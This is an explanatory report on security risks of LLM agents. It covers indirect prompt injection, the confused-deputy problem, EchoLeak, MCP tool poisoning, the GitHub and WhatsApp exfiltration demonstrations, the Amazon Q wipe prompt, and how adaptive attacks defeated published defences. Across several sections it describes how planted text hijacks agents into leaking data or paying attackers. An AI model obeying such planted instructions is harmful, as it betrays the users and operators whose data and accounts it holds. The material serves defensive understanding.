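# Security risks of LLM agents that act on model-generated messages

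## How an agent turns generated text into action

An LLM agent is a computer program in which a large language model (LLM) repeatedly chooses the next step towards a goal and other software carries it out. The model only reads text and predicts what text should follow. A chatbot shows the predicted text to a person, while an agent passes it to software that takes the action it describes, such as sending an email, running code or moving money. The software then returns the result to the model and prompts it for the next step. Any text a model writes that another component acts on is a model-generated message. Most security risks of agents arise when such a message is wrong, either because an attacker influenced it or because the model made a mistake.

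Large companies have gone furthest in scaling AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) report that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a news report on the survey, adds that it drew 1,719 online responses in May and June 2026. It also reports that use varies by business function. IT had the highest share, with 12 percent of all respondents scaling agents there, compared with 3 percent in manufacturing. Over a third of respondents work for billion-dollar organisations, so the overall figures probably overstate adoption at an ordinary firm.

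There is less official data on agent use. *AI Adoption Research*, a telephone survey of 3,500 firms for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found in early 2025 that 16 percent used any AI and 7 percent of those used agents, or roughly one firm in ninety overall. By June 2026, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) put use of any AI at 35 percent of businesses with ten or more staff, but its breakdown by technology has no category for agents.

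Much of the vocabulary for what can go wrong with agents comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes community-written security guidance. Software developers know it best for its ranked lists of ten risks, which first covered web applications and now also cover language-model applications and agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the first guide in a series from its Agentic Security Initiative, catalogues threats to agents for the developers, architects and security staff who build and defend them. The guide is voluntary, and anyone may copy and adapt it.

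### The loop

In *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) reduce an agent's working cycle to four steps: plan, select a tool, execute, update state. In practice the cycle starts with the context window, which is all the text the model reads before it writes. Software assembles this text, usually starting with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each tool the model may call. The user's request follows, then any outside material the task has brought in, such as emails, web pages or documents from a search. The model reads all of this as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words.

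The model then writes a message. If the next step needs a tool, the message contains a function name and arguments in a format the developer set in advance. Software extracts the name and arguments and runs the matching function with whatever passwords or keys the operator has given the agent. It appends the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. The loop stops when the agent reaches its goal, runs out of budget, or the model refuses to continue.

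Systems differ widely in how much the model decides. OWASP describes a range from workflows with hard-coded steps to agents in which the model's reasoning alone determines the next step.

Suppose Dana runs a small design studio and has an LLM assistant that can search her inbox and pay invoices from the studio's bank account. She asks it to pay the printer. A few seconds later, the assistant's context contains the following text, in this order:

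| Text in the context | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions: help with the accounts, pay only the invoices that the user asks about | The developer |
| Descriptions of two tools, `search_inbox` and `pay_invoice` | The developer |
| A request to pay this month's invoice from Corner Print | Dana |
| `search_inbox(query="Corner Print invoice")` | The model |
| An email with invoice 2207: £480 for brochures, payable to account 40112233 | Whoever sent the email |
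| `pay_invoice(payee="Corner Print", account="40112233", amount=480)` | The model |
| A confirmation that the payment went through | The bank's software |
| A sentence telling Dana that Corner Print has its money | The model |

The line that begins `pay_invoice` is a tool call, which is only text until software runs it. The model copied the account number from an email that anyone who knew Dana's email address could have sent. Dana never typed the number, and the developer never saw it. The assistant is still working properly, because it could not pay invoices if their contents had no influence on the payment.

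### Five recipients

Here the key message went to a tool. Agents also write to code interpreters, their own memory, other agents and people, and each recipient accepts some aspect of the message without checking it.

The programmer of a tool usually assumes that somebody wants any call that has the right name and well-formed arguments. `pay_invoice` can check that the account number has eight digits and that the balance covers £480, but not that Dana meant this account. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface in which the agent acts as client and the tool as server. It lets developers attach tools that someone else wrote without designing a new connection for each one.

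A code interpreter runs programs that the model writes, which is useful for jobs that no existing tool can do. It checks less than a tool does, because it will run any text that parses as a program, with whatever access to files and networks the machine allows, without checking that whoever submitted it was entitled to run it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the model, from a security engineer's point of view, as an "untrusted code generator" whose output must be checked before it runs.

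Memory is text that the agent stores and reads back, sometimes within one session and sometimes months later. The agent uses a stored note as if it was true when the model wrote it and is still true. Suppose Dana's assistant reads in an email that Corner Print banks at account 40112233 and saves the number in a note. Next month, that note enters the context as the agent's own record, with no sign that the number came from an email unless someone designed the memory to keep track of sources.

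In larger systems, a supervising agent may split up a job and write instructions for specialist agents. Each specialist treats these instructions much like a user's request, which is safe only if the supervisor is faithfully passing on what the user wants. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for this communication between agents, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools.

People are the last recipients of the model's text. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent safety and security, includes channels for alerts, approval and human takeover among an agent's core components. Dana's assistant might ask her whether to pay Corner Print £480, and she might press yes. She assumes that the question describes the payment that will follow, but it does not include the account number.

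### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

These assumptions would do less harm if the model reliably followed instructions only from Dana and the developer and treated everything else as information. Current models do not do this reliably because of how they work.

Older software had a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For years attackers could type a command into a web form and have the database run it. Parameterised queries ended this where programmers used them, because the database engine never interprets what someone types into the form as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process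 separates instructions from data. In the post's example, a recruiter's system scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve it. The model receives both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's as text that precedes its answer.

Many developers try to protect an agent by writing safety rules into its standing instructions. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) points out that the model processes those rules through the same attention mechanism (the part that weighs tokens against one another) as an attacker's text, so the rules and the attack compete on the same terms.

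Developers can wrap outside material in tags or train the model to prioritize the developer's instructions, and David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. Researchers have to measure how much harder for each model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposes a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data, for models that answer a single prompt, and a way to estimate it from the model's written output alone. *ASIDE* (2025) describes the test, which uses 9,160 pairs, each made up of an instruction and some data for it. Researchers insert an unrelated instruction, called a probe, into one part or the other. A model scores well if it follows the probe in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part.

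A score of this kind describes how a model tends to behave and doesn't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, so an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to work. The probes are also stray requests that make no attempt to deceive, so a good score on them is little evidence of how the model would handle text that someone has refined until it works.

The situation may improve. *ASIDE* proposes building the separation of instructions from data into the model's architecture. David C is more pessimistic and tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. Even a much cleaner separation would not protect Dana from a convincing invoice with a false account number. An invoice is itself a request from an outsider, and she wants her assistant to act on it, so a fraudster doesn't need to include any instruction to the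 model.

### Reading a message and running it

A chatbot has the same weakness, with smaller consequences. Qi and colleagues point out that an attack that produces misleading text in a chatbot can produce unauthorised code, leaked data or an irreversible action in an agent. They treat the risks as largely shared, but far more severe when the system has tools. Fokou argues that chatbots and agents differ in kind, because a chatbot produces content and an agent produces actions. Fokou has some interest in a sharp distinction, having also proposed an architecture that separates the part of an agent that reasons from the part that executes.

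The main practical change is that no person reads the text before the agent acts on it. Someone who reads a wrong account number in a chat window may notice it, or ring the printer. In the 2025 survey by DSIT, 84 percent of UK firms using AI said that people had at least some input into its outputs or decisions or checked them, and only 2 percent reported no checking at all. An assistant that pays invoices on its own is attractive because it removes that step. The loop increases the risk because the result of each action goes back into the context and shapes the next message. Qi and colleagues warn that a small early error can grow into a high-impact action later.

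### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone with less authority tricks it into using its own authority on their behalf. Suppose a stranger posing as the printer, Corner Print, emails Dana to say that it has changed banks, and adds a line telling the assistant to use the new account for every payment. Planting instructions in material that an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. The assistant has access to the studio's bank account, which the stranger lacks. When Dana next asks the assistant to pay the printer, the model reads the stranger's email along with the invoice and writes a `pay_invoice` call with the stranger's account number, and the software runs it.

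The call passes every check because it is well formed, the bank recognises the credential, and Dana is entitled to pay her own invoices. OWASP describes the confused deputy a little differently, as an agent that has more privileges than its user and is tricked. One of OWASP's remedies is to verify that whoever submitted the prompt has authority for the action. This would stop a junior clerk from using the assistant to make a payment above the clerk's limit, but it would not help Dana, who has full authority over the account and is not the one misusing it. The other remedy, giving the agent no more access than its work requires, would at least limit the loss.

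David C thinks developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but can only reduce the risk from a language model, which he calls an "inherently confusable deputy". The usual fix is to tie each request to the permissions of the party who made it. In Dana's case, that information is lost before the call reaches the payment software. The call contains her credential and an account number but no record of where the number came from. David C therefore advises designers to plan as if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call, and to constrain the system's actions with fixed rules outside the model. He suggests that a language model may not suit the job if the remaining risk is more than the system can tolerate.

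## Instructions planted in what an agent reads

The false email about Corner Print's bank account is an example of indirect prompt injection. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the technique and demonstrated it on applications they had built and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. They argued that once an application feeds retrieved text to a model, a stranger can affect the application's users without typing anything into it.

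### From planted text to harmful action

The attacker starts by putting text where an agent is likely to read it. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 41 test scenarios around places an outsider could plausibly control, including emails, customer reviews, comments in a software project, and web page adverts and sidebars.

The planted text has no effect until the agent's software copies it into the context window. A stranger who emails Dana cannot make her assistant open the message, so the stranger has to write one that the assistant will find while handling one of her requests. An email containing the words "Corner Print" and "invoice" would probably work, because the assistant searches the inbox for those words.

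If the model's next step serves the attacker's goal instead of Dana's, this is called a goal hijack. The software carries out that step like any other. The assistant may also finish Dana's original task, which makes the attack harder to notice.

In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues built, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline. Most agents keep a log of their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues think these logs are too long and complicated for people to check in practice.

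### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending an employee a single email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how the attack worked.

The email first had to pass a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI system, and the classifier let the email through.

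Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Such systems usually look for passages close in meaning to the user's question, so an email about one subject would surface only when someone asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email with sections on topics that employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in every section.

When an employee asked about one of these topics, Copilot read the email alongside internal material. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive information in Copilot's context and write it into a web address in the answer. Copilot had no tool for sending data outside the organisation, but the employee's browser automatically loads any image in an answer by requesting the image's address. If that address belongs to the attacker and contains the stolen data, the request delivers the data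 to the attacker.

Microsoft had two safeguards against this. A filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing the same link. The browser also loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it, so Teams made the request to the attacker's server. The email also included an instruction never to refer to it, which kept Copilot from naming it as a source.

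Copilot wrote its answer for a person to read, but the browser acted on it first. An operator who listed only Copilot's official tools would have concluded that it could not send data anywhere. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls the combination that makes such attacks possible a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to get data out.

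Willison had already seen simpler versions of this attack in a dozen products, including Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the Copilot flaw, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack worked only if the user clicked the link. EchoLeak required no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email.

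Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it on 11 June, according to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025). There is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The agent's own servers sent the request carrying the stolen data, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could have missed it.

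Ravia says that no setting available to an administrator would have stopped EchoLeak. Aim Labs sells a product meant to stop such attacks, so it benefits from the claim that existing safeguards are inadequate. Ravia's explanation of why the classifier failed is still convincing. An email that asks an employee to gather confidential information could be a normal business email, and nothing in its wording shows that the sender expects a machine to read it.

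### How often attacks succeed

EchoLeak shows that an injection can work against a widely used product, but not how often such attacks succeed. Researchers measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a particular test. The rate depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets and on whether the attacks are adaptive, meaning that someone revised them against the model or defence under test.

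Many researchers use *AgentDojo* (2024), which gives an agent simulated accounts for email, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. The original version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case combines a user's task, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attack text is placed where outside text would normally appear, such as the body of an email. When the agent has finished, software checks the simulated accounts to see what it did, such as whether it sent an email or transferred money. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, this avoids relying on another language model to judge the outcome. The attacks supplied with *AgentDojo* are fixed texts, and its creators call them relatively simple.

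In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. The model was then among those that best resisted *AgentDojo*'s attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this particular model, using some of the tasks in the simulated office and keeping the rest for testing. Their best new attack succeeded on 81 percent of the test tasks, with one attempt at each. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system under attack.

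CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to copying the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent, but it varied widely between tasks, as did the potential damage, so the average is a poor guide to the likely harm. Agents were easily induced to run a malicious script, which is dangerous. Attempts to make them steal files en masse succeeded less often, but such a theft would do great damage.

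Dziemian and colleagues used their 41 scenarios in a public competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants could revise their text after seeing the agent's response, so the attacks were adaptive. An attack usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and left no sign of it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were tested, but participants saw only random names for the models.

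Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because participants could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually know less. But the rates also count every failed attempt on the way to a working attack. Participants eventually found an attack that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them, or 35 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5, that 35 percent is a better guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve than the 0.5 percent rate.

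The researchers later replayed a selection of successful attacks on every model. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none of the attacks that succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's account of the competition, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, emphasizes the same pattern. An attacker whose method works on the strongest model can therefore expect it to work on many others. One template, which told the model that it was inside a simulation, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

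The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. Developers also publish their own tests in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic used a benchmark it had developed with the UK and US institutes and Gray Swan, the security firm that runs the competition. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time. For the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5 and 5.5 percent.

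Stored attacks do not adapt to the model they target. When Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, adapted its attacks to Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, 7.03 percent of single attempts succeeded, according to VentureBeat's report on the system card. That is 14 times the rate for one stored attack on the same model, although the scenarios also differed. Extra safeguards around the model reduced Shade's success rate to 2.09 percent.

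| Test | Model | Adaptive attacks? | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, attacks supplied with *AgentDojo* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 1 | 11% |
| CAISI, new attacks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 1 | 81% |
| Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Many per person | 0.5% of all attempts |
| Shade, coding | Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 1 | 7.03%; 2.09% with safeguards |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 1 or 15 | 0.5% or 5.5% |
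| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Opus 5 | No | 1 or 15 | 0.2% or 2.0% |

The tests in the table are too different for the fall from 81 percent to 0.2 percent to show steady progress. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is sounder because it uses the same benchmark, and it shows an improvement against attacks that people had already found.

### What repeated attempts do to the odds

Suppose an attack planted in an email works 1 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. The probability that 100 such emails all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent.

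Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success, but by less than they would if the attempts were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7 percent would have reached about 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after a hundred.

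Part of the reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works on a model 2 percent of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but 100 attempts now succeed in only about 43 percent of scenarios, because repeating the attack doesn't help where it can't work. CAISI saw a similar effect when it repeated its five malicious tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent, whereas 25 independent attempts with a 57 percent chance each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

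An attacker who sees why one email failed can write a better one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. In the public competition, the number of successful attacks on each model kept growing roughly in line with the number of attempts. For several models it grew faster for a while, possibly because participants had found a technique they could reuse. But a real target may notice the failed attempts and block the sender, which the competition did not simulate.

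Whether an attack's successes are independent hardly matters to an attacker who doesn't care which victims it works on. If one email has a 0.2 percent chance of working on each of 10,000 assistants that read it, the attacker can expect about 20 successes, whether or not they are correlated. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about agents that process thousands of outside messages a day.

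### Defences in the model and in front of it

Developers have tried to stop injections either by changing how the model treats outside text or by checking the text before the model reads it.

The easiest defense is to arrange the prompt differently, which doesn't require changing the model. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, so that the model reads the request last.

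Developers can also train the model on examples of attacks, rewarding it for continuing with the user's task. Many now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions rank above the user's and both rank above anything a tool returns. The hierarchy depends on the model recognising where each piece of text came from, and an attacker can write text that looks like the developer's.

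A detector is a separate model, usually a small one, that reads incoming text or the agent's output and blocks whatever it classifies as an attack. The classifier that EchoLeak evaded was a detector. Operators like detectors because they can add one to an agent without retraining anything, but they must accept some false alarms. If Dana's detector blocks every email that asks for money, it will block her real invoices too.

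MELON, a defence against planted instructions, runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise on the second run. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from outside text the agent read and not from the user.

Defences of all these kinds did well in their designers' own tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) then attacked 12 of them adaptively in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the 12 were meant to stop prompt injection, but some addressed jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get around the model's rules. In the automated attacks, a program proposed candidate texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best to produce the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 people.

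Adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching had let through as few as 1 percent of *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks, but they let through more than 95 percent of the adaptive ones. The failure rate of Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2 percent to 96 percent. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90 percent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 percent of the time. MELON failed 76 percent of the time against an attacker who knew nothing about it and 95 percent against one who knew how it worked. The second attacker told the model to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to write a summary.

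Many of the injected texts that worked presented the attacker's task as a step that had to come before the user's task, such as a routine check that company policy required. Repeating the user's request does not help much against such a text, because the attacker's task now appears necessary to complete that request. The text also does not look hostile to a detector.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on their attackers' computing power and let the automated attacker see the detectors' confidence scores, which someone emailing Dana would not have. Their results therefore show that these defences can fail, but not how much effort a real attack would take. They still recommend detectors as one layer of protection because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. They also compared automated search with human attackers on a subset of scenarios. The search succeeded 69 percent of the time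 and the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time, so a defence that withstands an automated attacker may still fail against people.

### What developers have improved since

Developers now test against adaptive attackers more often. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Without added safeguards, 8.0 percent of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered the rate to 7.6 percent, and its improved ones lowered it to 1.4 percent. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8 to 1.9 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from the surrounding software rather than the model.

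Claude Opus 5 did better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, citing the system card, that no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic had professional red-teamers (people hired to attack a system to find its weaknesses) test the previous model in 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. If the scenarios are a fair sample, zero successes in 129 is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 percent of scenarios. The result is strong, but it comes from the company that sells the model, and it covers only browsing, not the many other ways an agent takes in text.

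Scores on stored attacks may also overstate the robustness of newer models. Gray Swan shares attacks from its competitions with the developers to help them make their models more robust. If a developer trains on those attacks and then tests on similar ones, some of the improvement may not carry over to new kinds of attack. Attackers are improving as well. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), more capable models wrote better injections, so each new generation of models is likely to help both attackers and defenders.

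The developers do not claim to have solved the problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone will not be enough. They call for designs that limit what a hijacked model can do, such as CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from deciding the agent's actions, or a policy engine, which allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules.

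### Injections found in the wild

How much high success rates in tests matter depends partly on how many people attempt these attacks. In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers first looked for phrases typical of injections. Most matches were harmless, often articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini classify each match and then checked the results by hand.

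Much of what remained was not an attack. Some site owners had hidden jokes for AI assistants or asked them to add context to their summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or stay off their site, and one lured AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A few pages contained instructions meant to steal data, and several contained commands to delete files on the user's machine. Google judged these attempts crude and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

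The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute numbers, so this could be a small increase in a very small total.

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) points to faster growth. The company's security products inspect the text that customers send to AI systems, and their detections of malicious content in long prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of what they observed in May. Detections in short prompts stayed roughly level. Check Point Research reads this as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, because web pages and documents tend to make prompts long.

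That inference is plausible but weak. Prompt length is only a rough sign of where the text came from, and a longer prompt gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. Such false alarms can be common, as Google's first search showed. Check Point also sells protection against these attacks, and its figures count detections, not successful thefts.

The report also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses in which other researchers found about 15,300 injections, or roughly one for every 78,000 addresses. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that human visitors do not see. Different researchers, also cited in the report, confirmed ten cases meant to commit fraud, destroy data or steal access keys. These findings suggest that an agent browsing ordinary websites will rarely come across an injection, and even more rarely a dangerous one.

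The risk to someone like Dana is harder to estimate. Google's scan covered only public pages, left out most social media and began with a search for known phrases. It would have missed an email like the one Aim Labs wrote for EchoLeak, both because the email would be in a private inbox and because it wouldn't mention an AI.

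## Tool calls, permissions and generated code

An agent's tools and credentials determine how much damage an injection can do. No developer can yet guarantee that injections won't reach the model, so much of an agent's security depends on which tool calls the surrounding software will run.

Harmful calls usually look normal and carry a valid credential. OpenAI warns companies in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there.

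### How a permitted call does harm

In the simplest case, the model calls the right tool with a wrong argument, such as the fraudster's account number in Dana's payment to the printer.

An agent may also have permissions that its job does not require. Dana's assistant has to find and pay invoices. If its developer connected her whole email account, it can also forward and delete messages, which an attacker could exploit. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an attacker who emails an assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password reset messages and then delete them.

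These extra permissions often come with the user's credentials. An agent that logs in as a user can reach everything that user can, including client files last opened years ago. That access has accumulated over all the user's past work, but the agent needs only a small part of it for one task.

Several calls can also leak data together, even if each one looks fine when checked separately. The security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories. Anyone can read a public repository and file an issue (a bug report or request), but only people with the owner's permission can read a private one. GitHub provides an MCP server that lets agents work with both.

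Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers filed an issue containing hidden instructions against the game. They then played the part of the owner and asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent's actions came down to three kinds of call:

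| Call | Why the software allows it | What it does for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issues in the public repository | The owner asked for this | Brings the attacker's instructions into the context |
| Read the private repositories | The owner's credential covers them | Brings private data into the context |
| Open a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository | Owners may propose changes to their own code | Publishes the private data |

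The pull request contained the names of private projects, along with the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent had access to private material because the server worked through the user's account.

GitHub's server did what it was designed to do, so GitHub could not have fixed this by correcting the server. Invariant Labs, which sells software that enforces such rules, suggests a rule under which the software refuses calls to any other repository for the rest of the session once an agent has used one. This would have blocked the second call in the table, but it would also stop a programmer from having an agent copy a fix from one project to another. The rule covers only repository calls, so an agent with an email tool could still send out the contents of the one repository it may read.

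It can be hard to tell which tools can send data out. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes how an injected agent can do this through an MCP server for Slack that Anthropic once published. The agent posts a link to an outside server with stolen data in the address. Slack fetches any link in a message to show a preview, which sends the data to that server, much as the browser did in EchoLeak when it loaded an image. This works even in a private channel that only colleagues can read, where an operator might reasonably let an agent post.

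### Attacks through the tools themselves

An agent learns what its tools do from descriptions written in ordinary language. With MCP, each server supplies its own descriptions, and the agent's software copies them into the context. Whoever runs a server can therefore write text that the model reads before it calls any tool. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named the resulting attack "tool poisoning".

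A week later, Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) showed how a poisoned description can redirect calls to a different, trusted tool. The researchers connected an agent to a legitimate server that could list and send the user's WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker-controlled server with a tool that returned a fact of the day.

The user saw and approved a harmless description of the second tool. The next time that server started, it supplied a different description, and the agent's software did not notify the user. The new description contained instructions to send every WhatsApp message to the attacker's phone number, supposedly a proxy that would forward them, and to attach the user's recent chats. When the user next sent a message, the model wrote a call to the trusted WhatsApp tool containing the attacker's number and the chat history.

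The agent never had to call the fact tool, so isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent reads messages after decryption. The code editor Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi". The chats came after a long run of spaces, so the user would see them only by scrolling sideways.

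Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes a variant in which the poisoned description takes effect only when the user types a chosen phrase, such as "thank you". An attacker could choose a phrase that tends to appear alongside valuable data, such as the name of an internal project.

Invariant Labs also tried the WhatsApp attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The text that had worked in a tool description failed as a message. It made the agent leak the user's contacts only after the researchers disguised its opening as the end of a data record. They suspect that models give tool descriptions more weight than tool results, partly because of training on an instruction hierarchy. If so, an injection is more dangerous in a tool description than in an email or a web page.

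An agent's software could keep a copy of each approved tool description and ask the user to approve it again whenever the text changes. This would protect against a malicious change made after approval, but not against a description that was malicious from the start and that the user approved without reading closely. A rule that WhatsApp messages may go only to the user's contacts would have blocked the redirected message in either case.

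### Generated code and commands

Such a rule is possible because `send_message` does one thing and has a recipient to check. Coding agents usually have a more general tool, a shell, which runs any command the model writes. A shell command can read or delete any file and use any network connection available to the account that runs it. Restricting an agent's other tools therefore achieves little if it also has a shell.

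In July 2025 an attacker tried to exploit this in Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the extension's build system held a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automated process included that code in version 1.84.0. According to TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service*, the addition was a prompt that instructed the assistant to wipe the user's system and delete their cloud resources.

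AWS distributed the malicious version to users, but a syntax error kept the code from running. AWS revoked the token and released a clean version. The attacker's text reached users inside the product, so a filter on emails or web pages would not have examined it. The attacker got in through a build system token with excessive permissions, and the assistant's excessive access to files and cloud commands would have allowed the damage.

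Restricting a shell to a list of safe commands is difficult because some commands that seem safe can run other programs. Security researchers found that Amazon Q and Kiro, another AWS coding tool, ran commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` without asking the user, as AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025). People normally run these commands to search for files and display text, but `find` also has an option that runs another program on every file it finds, so permission to run `find` amounts to permission to run any program.

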